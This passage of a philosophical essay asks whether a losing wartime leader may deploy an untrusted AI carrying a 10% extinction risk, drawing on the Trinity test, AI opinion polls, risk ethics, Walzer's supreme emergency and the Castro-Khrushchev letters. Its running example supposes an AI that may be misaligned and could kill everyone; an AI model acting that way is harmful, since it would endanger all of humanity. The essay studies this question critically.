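Oppenheimer and General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, ordered the Trinity test to go ahead in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945. Many of the scientists there knew about the old fear that the atmosphere would ignite, and Fermi jokingly took bets on it. James Conant, a senior government science adviser, was so stunned by the length of the flash that for a moment he thought the atmosphere had ignited.

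Daniel Ellsberg, a former US nuclear war planner who wrote about the episode, found no evidence that the scientists had told civilian authorities about the danger. According to Time, Bethe told a Senate committee after the war that atomic bombs were "extremely unlikely" to ignite the air or the sea. Hitler may have known more than the American public. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) quotes the Nazi armaments minister Albert Speer, who recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise him that a chain reaction would stay under control. By Speer's account, Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the thought of ruling a burning planet.

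Nobody outside the project had consented to the risk, in the United States or in neutral Sweden. The best defence of Groves and Oppenheimer is hypothetical consent, since people who understood the calculations and feared a German bomb might have agreed to the test. But Germany had surrendered by July 1945. The United States was still fighting Japan, but it was winning, and its leaders were not facing ruin.

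Ord doubts that a single nation, let alone a handful of scientists, had the right to decide for humanity that the checking had been thorough enough. Secrecy made the checking worse, because no outsider could review the calculations and the scientists had a motive to believe them, since the bomb would help their country. Ord suggests that the project could have asked one team to make the strongest case against going ahead and another to repeat the analysis independently. The project could have done both in secret, though neither would have amounted to public consent.

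A later mistake shows why such checks matter. In 1954 scientists at Los Alamos predicted that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield 5 megatons. It yielded three times as much, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. The fallout reached Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, who had not agreed to the risk.

### What people tell pollsters

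The public knows far more about AI today than it knew about the bomb in 1945, and pollsters have asked what people want. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, asked 3,128 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slows AI development, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer such rules. Of those surveyed, 80% chose keeping the rules, 9% chose speed, and the rest were unsure.

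The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI in autumn 2025. Of those surveyed, 64% thought that nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. Because the 64% includes people who would accept superhuman AI once it is proven safe and controllable, it does not show majority support for a permanent ban.

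Opinion elsewhere is more mixed. In early 2025, the Pew Research Center asked more than 28,000 people in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. Concern was highest in the United States and Italy, at about 50%, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%. Answers about daily life are weak evidence of how people would view a risk of extinction.

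Even a well-designed poll is not consent, because the people who answer it have not agreed to take the risk and cannot agree for people who were not polled. They usually know nothing about the particular system a leader might deploy, and their answers bind nobody. None of these three questions mentioned a losing war, in which people might accept dangers they would reject in peacetime. Polls are more useful for testing a leader's claim that the public would have agreed. An American president who made that claim would have to explain why people who wanted safety rules in peacetime, even if they slowed progress, would have given them up and accepted a one-in-ten chance of extinction.

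## What moral theories say about imposing risk on others

The leader cannot show that 8 billion people have agreed to the gamble, so any defence of it cannot rely on their consent. Such a defence may still be possible, since surgeons operate on unconscious patients and governments build airports over objections. Philosophers who write about risk mostly add up the expected benefits and harms, ask what rights people have against being endangered, or ask whether someone could justify the decision to each person separately.

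### Adding up the expected benefits and harms

Someone who reasons by expected value makes the same kind of calculation as the leader but counts everyone's life equally. By that standard, deploying the AI would be right only if keeping the leader in power did as much good as saving about 2.7 billion lives.

Giving foreigners' lives less weight does not help the leader much. Suppose the losing country has 50 million people and the leader gives foreigners no weight at all. A 10% chance of extinction still means 5 million expected deaths at home, so victory would have to be worth about 17 million citizens' lives. That is conceivable only if the enemy intends mass murder. If a foreigner's life counts for one-hundredth of a citizen's, the required value of victory rises to 43 million citizens' lives.

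The running example assumes that defeat does not endanger humanity, and the answer can change if it does. Suppose defeat carried a 30% chance of extinction, perhaps because the enemy would then deploy an untrusted AI of its own. The overall chance of extinction would be 27% if the leader held back and 25% if the leader deployed the AI, so deploying would be slightly safer. The two options would be equally dangerous if defeat carried a 25% chance of extinction.

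A leader could also argue that the AI would protect humanity from other dangers. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), Aaronson wrote that even before AI he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century far above 2%, because of nuclear war, climate change and other threats. He thought the race to build generative AI was at least as likely to be central to saving humanity as to ending it. If a safe AI would halve all other extinction risk, that risk would have to exceed 18% for the leader's gamble to improve humanity's chances. The leader would also have to explain how a weapon could reduce those dangers, and why humanity could not get the same protection later from a safer system.

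These calculations assume a 10% risk, but that estimate may be wrong. Hansson argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that experts have made mistakes before, and that a rational decision-maker should allow for another. Suppose the leader's advisers calculate a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, but there is a 1% chance that their analysis is unsound and the true risk is 10%. The overall risk is then about one in 1,000, a thousand times what they calculated.

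Expected-value reasoning therefore gives a clear answer in the running example, but many philosophers reject the method because it ignores who gains and who loses. A less dangerous AI might threaten only the 9 million people of one neutral country, again with a 10% chance of killing them all. That is 900,000 expected deaths. If victory would save 4 million of the leader's own citizens, and the AI raises the chance of victory by 30 percentage points, deploying it saves 1.2 million lives on average, so the total favours deployment. The neutral citizens bear all of the new risk and gain nothing. In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) describes the usual objection that such sums treat separate people as parts of one large person.

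### The right not to be endangered

Rights theorists start from each person's right not to be killed. That right would protect people poorly if others were free to endanger them, so each person also has a claim not to face a serious risk of death from someone else's act, unless they have given up that claim. The leader's order exposes the farmer in the neutral country to such a risk, and the farmer has not given up the claim. The order therefore infringes the farmer's rights, however much good a victory would do for other people.

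People can have a complaint against someone who puts them at risk even if no one gets hurt. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, borrows an example in which Jones puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the chamber, points the gun at Smith and pulls the trigger. If the gun does not fire, Smith is unharmed but still has a serious complaint. The leader's gamble similarly exposes everyone to a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

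If people had an unlimited right against being put at risk, nobody could do much, because nearly every act endangers somebody. A driver may hit a pedestrian, and a cook may start a fire that spreads next door. In *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, Holm (2016) examines two solutions. One ignores risks below some threshold, and the other allows risks as long as the victims receive compensation. Holm finds serious practical problems with both, and thinks the paralysis problem may make the right untenable unless someone can justify a particular threshold.

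*Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, accepts that rights may lapse when the probability of harm is small enough, but says nobody has yet set a threshold. It adds that a fixed limit would be implausible anyway, because an acceptable risk depends partly on the benefits. An ambulance driver, for example, may take risks that a joyrider may not. This uncertainty does little to help the leader's case, because any threshold high enough to permit a 10% risk of death would also permit Russian roulette with a ten-chambered revolver. The lack of an agreed threshold matters much more for a risk of one in a million.

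Compensation works for many everyday risks. The philosopher Robert Nozick counted people as fully compensated if they end up no worse off than they would otherwise have been. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who loses an arm to debris from an aeroplane. Jeb is one of ten million people who never fly but live under flight paths, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of such an injury. The airlines could pay $500,000 to each person who is hurt, or 50 cents to everyone in advance. Both schemes are worth the same to each person on average, but Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb that his 50 cents had settled the matter.

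Extinction would leave nobody to compensate, so the leader could only pay people in advance. Paying everyone the value US agencies put on preventing a death, with proportionally less for people in poorer countries, would cost about 12 years of world economic output. A losing government could not afford this, and those who died would have had little time to benefit from the money.

Hayenhjelm, in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, considers repair as well as payment, and argues that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm that exceeds what people could realistically repair. Extinction is about as irreparable as a harm can be. But a single death is irreparable too, so a ban on every risk of irreparable harm would forbid driving and again leave people unable to do almost anything. The principle is more useful if it is limited to harm so widespread that no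 society is left able to help the survivors.

Hansson proposes a different solution, based on fair exchange. He argues that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. For instance, drivers endanger one another, but nearly all of them benefit from being able to drive. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, also weighs the rights of both those who impose risks and those exposed to them, because a ban on risky acts would restrict everyone's freedom.

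This seems the best of the three replies because it explains why driving is permissible without relying on an arbitrary number or an impossible payment. It also counts against the leader, because the farmer gets nothing from the AI and imposes no comparable risk in return. The leader could try to create an exchange by promising outsiders the AI's benefits, but the benefits would have to outweigh the risk to them, and they would have to be able to rely on the promise. A rights theorist may still allow an emergency to override the farmer's claim, but would need a further argument for that.

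### What nobody could reasonably reject

Contractualists ask whether someone could justify an act to each person it affects. Their best-known theory comes from the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as rules for behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this with Kant's idea that we should treat people as ends and never merely as means.

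On Scanlon's view, people may object to a principle only because of what it does to them, and may not add their objections together. It is unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden someone else much more. In one of Scanlon's examples, Jones is suffering painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. No viewer would lose anything comparable to what Jones suffers, so the rescuers should help him, however many people are watching.

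Contractualists disagree about what each person is objecting to when an act only creates a risk. In the *ex ante* form, people object to their prospects before anyone knows the outcome, so a small chance of death counts for much less than death. In the *ex post* form, they object to how their lives turn out. Scanlon defended the ex post form in 1998 but later changed his mind, crediting the philosopher Johann Frick.

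*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) uses one of Frick's cases to show the difference. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated, and there is time to make only one of two vaccines. Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with a permanently paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, each child's prospects are worth 8 with Vaccine 1 and 9.99 with Vaccine 2.

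An ex ante contractualist chooses Vaccine 2, because it gives every child better prospects. Frick points out that a guardian who cared only about one child would choose it too. An ex post contractualist considers the thousand or so children who will probably die if Vaccine 2 is used. Each of them would have a stronger objection to Vaccine 2 than a child left with a paralysed leg would have to Vaccine 1, so the ex post contractualist chooses Vaccine 1.

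Most people would probably prefer Vaccine 2. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (James 2012) defends the ex ante form partly because the ex post form makes much of public policy hard to justify. Under the ex post form, if a project is almost certain to kill somebody eventually, that person's objection outweighs everyone else's, so nobody could justify building a bridge or running an airline.

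Rüger replies with a case that is a problem for the ex ante form of contractualism. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, and you must choose where he shoots. He will either shoot at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or shoot at the 25 boxes made of heavy glass, disfiguring but not killing the people inside. If Zeta is visible in the ordinary box, a contractualist would save her, because death is far worse than disfigurement.

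Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which box. If life with the disfigurement is worth 9.5 out of 10, each hostage's prospects are worth 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. An ex ante contractualist of Frick's kind must now let the person in the ordinary box die. It is hard to see why making the boxes opaque should justify letting that person die.

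Suikkanen tries to combine the two forms by letting people object both to how their lives turned out and to the risks they lived under. With Vaccine 1, a child can object to the paralysed leg and to having been certain to get it, while with Vaccine 2, a child who dies can object to the death and to a risk of only 0.1%. If complaints about risk carry enough weight, Vaccine 2 is permissible. Some version of the view can therefore match whatever verdict seems right in such cases, which Suikkanen counts as a strength. It is also a weakness, because the theory can't be applied until someone decides how much weight a risk carries.

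### When everyone lives or everyone dies

The dispute between ex ante and ex post contractualists matters much less in the running example. Steuwer shows why with three imaginary ways of saving the United States from a comet, each of which endangers 40 million Californians. In the first, a roulette wheel drops a ball that kills exactly one of them. In the second, each Californian has a different gun pointed at them, and each gun has a separate one-in-40-million chance of killing its target. In the third, a gas has a one-in-40-million chance of turning toxic and killing all of them.

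| Case | Chance that anyone dies | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roulette wheel | 100% | 1 in 40 million | 1 |
| Guns | 63% | 1 in 40 million | 1 |
| Gas | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million | 1 |
| The leader's AI | 10% | 10% | 800 million |

Contractualists disagree about the wheel because someone is sure to die even though each person's risk is tiny. With the gas, the chance that anyone dies is the same as the chance that a particular person dies. No one person ends up with a stronger objection than the others, so it makes no difference whether people object to their prospects or to the possible outcomes, discounted by how unlikely those outcomes are.

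The same is true of the leader's AI. It may already be obedient or misaligned when the leader deploys it, so the 10% may describe only the leader's ignorance. But everyone faces the same outcome, so this ignorance doesn't hide a particular victim the way the opaque boxes do. In both forms of the theory, the farmer objects to a 10% risk of death in return for nothing. The two forms would again have different implications if the AI were almost certain to kill a few bystanders without killing everyone, as it might in a real war.

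### The leader's own objection

The farmer's objection still has to be stronger than anyone's objection to holding back, which is a problem because contractualists don't add different people's objections together. Suppose the enemy will execute the leader after an ordinary defeat. Without the AI, the leader has a 90% chance of dying. With it, the chance is 60% (50% from execution and 10% from extinction). The AI lowers the leader's risk by 30 percentage points and raises the farmer's by 10. If contractualists compare people one at a time and look only at these numbers, the leader has the stronger claim, even if 8 billion people are in the farmer's position.

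Frick found a similar problem in a case about miners. One miner is trapped and will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could make the mine safer, cutting every other worker's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. If there are a million other workers, 20,000 more of them will die on average if the money goes to the rescue, but the trapped miner still has the strongest individual claim. Frick accepted that letting so many people die would be wrong, and concluded that contractualism must be combined with other principles, including a concern for how many people die. Rüger doubts that the theory is worth much if its defenders can add another principle whenever it gives the wrong answer.

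Contractualists can answer the leader without borrowing from another theory. They judge general principles, and Suikkanen points out that the risks people face under a principle accumulate over their lives. If every leader facing execution could impose a 10% risk of extinction, the farmer's total risk would reach 34% after four gambles, more than the 30 percentage points a leader gains from one, and 52% after seven. The leader cannot reply with a principle that covers only this war, because Scanlon allows only reasons that anyone in the same position would have.

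Scanlon also counts reasons besides a person's chance of survival, such as control over one's own body. The trapped miner is asking for help, whereas the leader wants to endanger people who pose no threat. Someone who needs a transplant may not take a stranger's kidney by force, even if they would gain far more from it than the stranger would lose.

Another reply draws on Steuwer's own view that people may add objections together when each is strong enough to be relevant to the competing one. A viewer's annoyance is not relevant to Jones's electric shocks, but a 10% risk of death is surely relevant to a 30-point one. The objections of 8 billion people would then easily outweigh the leader's. Together, these replies make a good case that the farmer could reasonably reject the leader's principle, but simply comparing individual risks does not establish this.

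### Whether any risk of extinction is acceptable

Nobody can reduce the risk of extinction to zero, so a rule against imposing any such risk would again lead to paralysis. Aaronson's "Faust parameter" of 2% looks like a more practical limit. But *Should GPT exist?* (2023) defines it as the highest chance of existential catastrophe a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, which is narrower than Häggström's summary suggests. Aaronson wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

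Readers confused this limit with his estimate of the danger, which was also about 2%. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson jokes that he got the estimate by taking the geometric mean of the roughly 50% that his most worried friends considered sane and the 0.1% that his other friends did, which gives about 2.2%. Neither figure justifies the leader's gamble. The limit is the risk one person would accept for a benefit that everyone would share, and everyone would not share the benefit of one leader staying in power. The leader's 10% is also five times the limit.

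Häggström warns about repeated risks because they compound. If each gamble carries an independent 2% risk, humanity has a 98% chance of surviving one, about a 96% chance of surviving two (0.98 × 0.98), and a 0.98^n chance of surviving n.

| Number of gambles | Chance of surviving them all at 2% each | At 10% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 90% |
| 7 | 87% | 48% |
| 10 | 82% | 35% |
| 35 | 49% | 2.5% |
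| 100 | 13% | 0.003% |

To keep the total risk from 100 gambles to 2%, each could carry a risk of only about one in 5,000. This calculation assumes that the risks are independent. If all AI systems shared the same hidden flaw or none had it, surviving the first gamble would be good evidence about the rest, and the total would stay close to 2% even if each gamble carried a 2% risk. The risks are probably partly correlated, and later systems may be more dangerous because they are more capable. Häggström's basic point still holds, because a leader who uses up some of the acceptable risk leaves less for everyone else's decisions.

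Häggström declines to name a limit of his own. He thinks the current risk from AI is at least 10%, far above any level he would accept. He also thinks developers should have to show convincingly that a system is safe enough before they release it. It seems fair to demand the same of a leader, who knows more about the AI than the farmer does and chooses whether to use it.

The theories disagree most about very small risks. In Steuwer's comet cases, the choice is between using a gas that endangers everyone in California and taking a measure that will make one man in Florida lose his leg. Steuwer concludes that contractualists of both kinds should accept the gas, because a one-in-40-million risk of death is trivial for each person. If the gas posed the same risk to all 8 billion people, this reasoning would permit 200 expected deaths to save one leg. Someone adding up expected harms would refuse.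 For risks this small and widely shared, contractualism may be too permissive, even though people often turn to it for protection against being sacrificed to the greater good.

### What could justify a small risk

The best defence of imposing a small risk combines fair exchange with contractualism. Everyone needs to be able to act without first asking everyone else's permission, and everyone benefits when others can do the same. People therefore have good reason to accept a principle that allows small risks if those exposed share in the benefits and whoever creates the risk takes proper care. For a farmer with 40 years left to live, a one-in-a-million risk of death shortens life by about 21 minutes on average. The benefit of a slightly better medicine or a shorter disruption to trade could easily outweigh that loss.

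To rely on this defence, a leader would first have to reduce the risk to roughly that level, after allowing for the chance that the advisers are wrong. Outsiders would have to be able to check the estimate, since the leader has a strong motive to believe a low one. The leader would also have to count the gambles that other governments would take under the same principle, and make sure the farmer would benefit from the AI even if the leader later lost interest in sharing it.

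The leader would also need to have looked for a safer way to get the same benefit. Endörfer cites the philosopher Yunmeng Cai, who argues that people can reasonably reject a risk if a less dangerous method would achieve something similar. Lenman (2008), in *Contractualism and risk imposition*, gives moral weight to the aims an act is consistent with, whatever the person acting really intends. An engineer who tests a bridge thoroughly acts consistently with wanting everyone who crosses it to live, even if he only wants to be paid. Deploying an unverified AI is much harder to reconcile with wanting the farmer to live when the leader could surrender or ask for a ceasefire. In the running example, the losing country and most of its people would survive a surrender, which would pose no risk to the farmer.

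## Whether facing destruction can justify the gamble

The leader's moral case is strongest when the enemy means to kill everyone who surrenders, because surrender is then no alternative. In the running example, most of the losing country's people would survive a defeat, but a people facing massacre or enslavement would not, and some philosophers think such a people may do things that would otherwise be wrong. This moral argument draws most on the work of Michael Walzer, and its legal counterpart is the plea of necessity.

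### Walzer's supreme emergency

Winston Churchill wrote of a "supreme emergency" in December 1939, when he wanted Britain to lay mines in the waters of neutral Norway to stop iron ore from reaching Germany. Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), thought Churchill was exaggerating at that date, but he kept the phrase for a kind of danger he believed to be real. His argument runs roughly like this:

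1. People who are not fighting have a right not to be attacked, and the hope of winning a war is not enough to override it.
2. Some defeats are far worse than ordinary ones, because the enemy will massacre or enslave a whole people.
3. Leaders may sacrifice themselves to uphold the moral law, but they may not sacrifice the people they are responsible for.
4. Leaders may therefore override the rights of innocent people if the danger is imminent, if it is of this unusual and horrifying kind, and if they have no other way to avert it.
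5. The victims keep their rights, so leaders who override them still do wrong.

The threat must be both imminent and worse than an ordinary defeat. A distant threat leaves time for other measures, and an ordinary defeat does not justify killing innocent people, however close it is. *Even Dirtier Hands in War* also lists the condition that the state must be the victim of aggression, which would exclude a leader who started the war and is now losing it.

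Walzer's main example is the British bombing of German cities. After France fell in June 1940, Britain had no army that could fight Germany on the Continent, and bombers were its only weapon that could reach Germany. They flew at night and could not accurately hit anything much smaller than a city. Walzer describes the choice as wagering a definite crime, the killing of German civilians, against an immeasurable evil, a Nazi victory. He thought the bombing was defensible only while that victory was a real and close possibility. As The Past's *War Classics* summarises his view, nothing justified the mass killing of civilians once Germany was clearly going to lose. But the bombing grew heavier as the danger receded, and in February 1945 it killed about 25,000 people in Dresden.

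British leaders could roughly limit the harm they did by deciding how many bombers to send. A leader who deploys an untrusted AI can't limit the harm in this way, and so risks one immeasurable evil to avoid another.

### Objections to the exception

Critics often complain that Walzer puts states above persons. He agreed that a person under attack may use force only against the attacker, even to stay alive, and admitted he found it hard to explain why a community may do more. Reiner (2015), in *'Supreme Emergencies', Ontological Holism, and Rights to Communal Membership*, defends him. On Reiner's reading, a political community matters only because of its importance to its members. It shapes who they are, so its destruction is a moral disaster for them. This answers the complaint well but doesn't help the losing leader much, because the farmer in the neutral country has the same interest in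 a community's survival.

Critics also worry that the exception will spread. Britain formally ordered that civilian morale be made the main target in February 1942, when the Soviet Union and the United States were already in the war. *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* considers whether a country's enemies could also invoke the exception, and *Contemporary Terrorist Organizations and the Threat to Michael Walzer's Defense* (2009) argues that it is broad enough for terrorists to use, although Walzer condemns terrorism. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady thought it safer to deny the exception to everyone. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, replies that Walzer strictly limited it to nations that are fighting a just war and have no other way to avoid an imminent and morally disastrous defeat.

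Lund is right about the theory, but in a war the leader usually decides whether the conditions hold. The leader has a motive to describe any defeat as the end of the nation and may be the only one who has seen the intelligence.

The most basic objection to the exception is that it permits killing innocent people. Primoratz, in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, notes that some just war theorists treat the protection of civilians as absolute, while others would override it in extreme cases. An absolutist has to tell a people facing extermination to accept it if they can escape only by killing innocent people. Most of us would find that hard to say, which is why Walzer's view has lasted.

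The leader might claim not to need the exception, since nobody deploying an AI intends to kill the farmer. But in *The supreme emergency of war*, Neu argues that Walzer was wrong to reserve supreme emergency for intentional killing, because leaders are already in one when they have moral reasons to do something they foresee will kill innocent people. Neu is discussing deaths that leaders expect, whereas the AI creates only a chance of them. But a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone is a large part of what the leader is choosing, even if the deaths would be unintended.

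Walzer answers the charge that he excuses murder by saying that the act stays wrong even when a leader has to do it. Philosophers call this the problem of *dirty hands*. A leader who does what is necessary in an emergency is still guilty and owes the victims an acknowledgement. Walzer saw such an acknowledgement in Britain's cool treatment of Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, after the war. Some critics think it makes no sense to call an act both required and wrong, but Lund thinks it does if morality contains several principles that can conflict. Either way, guilt is a weak restraint on a leader who expects to be dead or in prison within months.

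### Prison, lost territory and genocide

Suppose first that the leader alone faces prison. The danger may be imminent, but it threatens one person rather than a people. The leader could not even claim ordinary self-defence against the farmer, who has nothing to do with the prosecution. The same would be true if the leader faced execution, since Walzer denies that individuals may attack innocent people to save their own lives.

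A state facing loss of territory has a more serious grievance. In March 1940 Finland ceded about a tenth of its land to the Soviet Union, which had attacked it, and more than 400,000 people left their homes. The loss was terrible and plainly unjust, but Finland survived as an independent democracy, so losing the territory did not destroy the Finns as a people. The verdict could change if the conqueror meant to murder or enslave the people living on the land, but because of that intent rather than the loss of territory.

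In his later essay "Emergency Ethics", Walzer defined a supreme emergency as a time when "our deepest values and our collective survival are in imminent danger". The definition requires both dangers. If a danger to values were enough, the leader of nearly every losing side could claim the exception by stretching "deepest values" to cover a lost province or a humiliating peace.

A people facing genocide meets both conditions. In Rwanda in 1994, at least half a million Tutsi were murdered in about 100 days, while foreign governments that could have intervened did not. It would be grotesque to tell people in that position to expect a tolerable life after defeat.

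The leader has this stronger case if, in the running example, the enemy will kill all 50 million citizens if it wins. Holding back then carries a 90% chance of genocide, or 45 million expected deaths at home. With the AI, the citizens die in the 50% of cases that end in defeat and the 10% that end in extinction, which comes to 30 million expected deaths. Using the AI therefore saves 15 million citizens on average, but it also causes 795 million expected deaths among the 7.95 billion people abroad, or 53 for each citizen saved.

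If everyone's life counts equally, and the AI still offers a 40% chance of victory, the gamble does more good than harm only when the chance of extinction is below about one in 530. That limit is much higher than the one for keeping a leader in office, so the threat of genocide does strengthen the case for the gamble, but a 10% risk is still far above the limit.

The result is similar if we count communities. The United Nations has 193 member states. A gamble that raises one country's chance of survival by 30 percentage points but carries a 10% chance of extinction threatens the other 192 and destroys about 19 of them on average. Walzer suggested that we can live in a world where people sometimes murder individuals, but not in one where whole peoples are massacred or enslaved. If that is why a people may break the rules to survive, it is also a reason not to risk destroying every people.

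### Whether self-defence can endanger bystanders

It may seem unreasonable to apply these calculations to someone who is about to be murdered. Few people would expect a victim to add up other people's expected deaths before fighting back, and a right of self-defence does not usually depend on numbers. For example, a woman may kill three men who are trying to kill her.

But the farmer, unlike those three men, is not an attacker. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1991 that a victim may not kill a bystander to escape an attacker, because the bystander has done nothing to lose the right to life. If a gunman chases you, you may shoot him, but you may not grab a passer-by as a shield.

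A ban on every risk to bystanders would again be too strict. Most people would let you fire back at the gunman in a nearly empty street, even though the bullet might go through a window and hit somebody, but they would not let you throw a grenade into a full bus to kill a gunman on board. How much danger you may create depends on how likely and how grave the harm is, how many people it threatens, and whether you could escape some other way. Walzer accepts that soldiers may attack military targets knowing that civilians nearby could die, but says they must accept extra danger themselves to reduce the danger to civilians. The losing leader instead moves danger from the losing country to everyone else.

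The farmer's country could also invoke Walzer's exception. Once the leader is about to deploy the AI, each neutral country faces a one-in-ten chance of annihilation within weeks, which is both imminent and horrifying. A neutral government might therefore bomb the data centre that runs the AI, and it could argue for bombing the surrounding city if that were the only way to stop the deployment. The exception would then allow the people facing genocide to endanger their neighbours and allow those neighbours to kill them for it. An exception meant to protect peoples from destruction should not give every other people a reason to attack the one it was protecting.

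Somebody might answer that morality sometimes permits both sides to fight, as when two castaways struggle for a plank that can hold only one. But this would at most permit the leader to try. The neutral country would have no duty to put up with the gamble, and neither would the leader's own officers, who have families and neighbours to protect.

### Putting one's own people first

Defenders of national partiality think all this undervalues the bond between a leader and a people. Citizens share institutions and a history, and have made sacrifices for one another. They appointed the leader to protect them in particular, or at least depend on the leader to do so. A leader who gave exactly the same weight to a stranger abroad might seem as cold as a father who tossed a coin to decide whether to rescue his own daughter or someone else's. Walzer's third premise relies on the same feeling.

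The gamble is easier to justify if the leader gives citizens' lives more weight than foreign lives. To justify the 10% risk in the genocide case, each citizen's life would have to count for 53 foreign lives. At a 1% risk it would have to count for about five, which some people would accept when deciding whom to save. If the leader may weigh lives this way at all, such partiality could therefore decide whether the gamble is justified for risks between about one in 530 and a few per cent.

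That is doubtful, because saving your own people first is different from endangering others to save them. The father may swim past a drowning stranger to reach his daughter, but he may not drown the stranger to save her. David Miller, a prominent defender of national ties, gives compatriots priority mainly in providing help and resources, and holds that we must not violate the basic rights of foreigners either. On his kind of view, a government may fund its own hospitals before anyone else's, but it may not risk the life of a farmer in a neutral country by gambling on a weapon.

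A bolder partialist could say that a leader's duty to citizens is strong enough to override some foreigners' rights in an emergency. This seems right for small violations. A government whose people were about to be murdered could march them across a neutral border without permission, or seize a neutral ship to evacuate them. The claim is much harder to extend to risking everyone's death, partly because the farmer's government has an equally strong duty to the farmer. Partiality is also supposed to serve the people it favours. Even if those 50 million citizens consented to every risk to themselves, many have relatives abroad, and most would probably want something of humanity to outlast them.

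### The letters between Castro and Khrushchev

In October 1962, Cuban leader Fidel Castro thought the United States was about to invade his country, and he urged the Soviet Union to use nuclear weapons, which could have killed people all over the world. American spy planes had photographed launch sites for Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy had ordered a naval blockade.

Around two in the morning on October 27, Castro went to see the Soviet ambassador in Havana, Aleksandr Alekseev, to write to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. He stayed until seven and re-dictated the letter dozens of times. Alekseev (1962), in *Ciphered Telegram from Ambassador to Cuba Alekseev to the Central Committee*, reported that he could not follow Castro's complicated phrasing and asked whether he wanted the Soviet Union to strike first. Castro replied that he did not want to say so directly,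 but that if the Americans attacked Cuba, the two allies should not wait for an American nuclear strike and should "erase them from the face of the earth". He saw only a 5% chance that no attack would come.

In a letter to Khrushchev dated October 26, 1962, Castro wrote that he expected an American attack within 24 to 72 hours (*Cuban Missile Crisis*, Khrushchev and Castro, 1962). He thought an air strike on selected targets was most likely and a full invasion less likely but possible. If the Americans invaded to occupy the island, he wrote, the Soviet Union must never let them strike first with nuclear weapons, and "that would be the moment to eliminate this danger forever". He added, "However harsh and terrible the solution, there would be no other."

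On October 28, Khrushchev wrote to Castro that he had reached an agreement with Kennedy under which the Soviet Union would withdraw the missiles and the United States would promise not to invade Cuba. He first addressed Castro's proposal two days later. He wrote that Castro had asked the Soviet Union to launch a nuclear strike first, which would have started a thermonuclear world war. "I find your proposal to be wrong, even though I understand your reasons," he told Castro. He said that Cuba would have burned first and its people would have "perished heroically", but that Communists struggled against imperialism to win, not to die.

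Khrushchev was blunter in private, remarking in *Notes of N.S. Khrushchev [on a Letter to Fidel Castro]* (Khrushchev, 1962) that Castro had suggested nuclear war "because he was desperate". He compared Castro to a peasant in a poem who is being mauled by a bear. A hired hand saves the peasant by killing the bear with an axe, and the peasant scolds him for spoiling the bearskin.

Castro protested on October 31, in a reply that Getchell (2018) prints in *The Cuban Missile Crisis and the Cold War*. He denied having suggested an attack in the middle of the crisis. He said he had meant that once the Americans attacked Cuba, where Soviet troops would be dying beside Cubans, the Soviet Union should act without hesitation and not let the enemy use nuclear weapons first. He recalled the German surprise attack of 1941 and did not want the Soviet Union to suffer another. He wrote that Cubans had known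 they "would have been annihilated" in a nuclear war.

### What Castro meant

People have argued about the letter ever since. In memoirs published in 1990, Khrushchev claimed that Castro had wanted a pre-emptive strike to keep the Americans from destroying the missiles. When the letters came out that year, the Los Angeles Times' *Castro Urged Soviet Nuclear Attack in '62* and the Deseret News' *Letter shows Castro opposed pre-emptive strike against U.S.* (1990) drew nearly opposite conclusions from the same text. Each headline is partly right, because Castro did urge the Soviet Union to use nuclear weapons before the United States did, but only if the Americans invaded to occupy Cuba.

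A bad translation probably doesn't explain the quarrel. At a 1992 conference in Havana, Alekseev blamed his imperfect Spanish, according to *Fidel Castro—Nikita Khrushchev Messages During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962*, a blog's summary of a book about the meeting. But he had told Moscow at the time that the translation was correct (Alekseev, 1962, *Cable from Soviet Ambassador to Cuba Alekseev to USSR Foreign Ministry*), and Castro later checked it against his drafts. The Russian copy, translated back into English in *Telegram from Fidel Castro to N. S. Khrushchev* (Castro, 1962), should have alarmed Khrushchev less than the original, since its reference to a moment for "considering the elimination of such a danger" is if anything milder.

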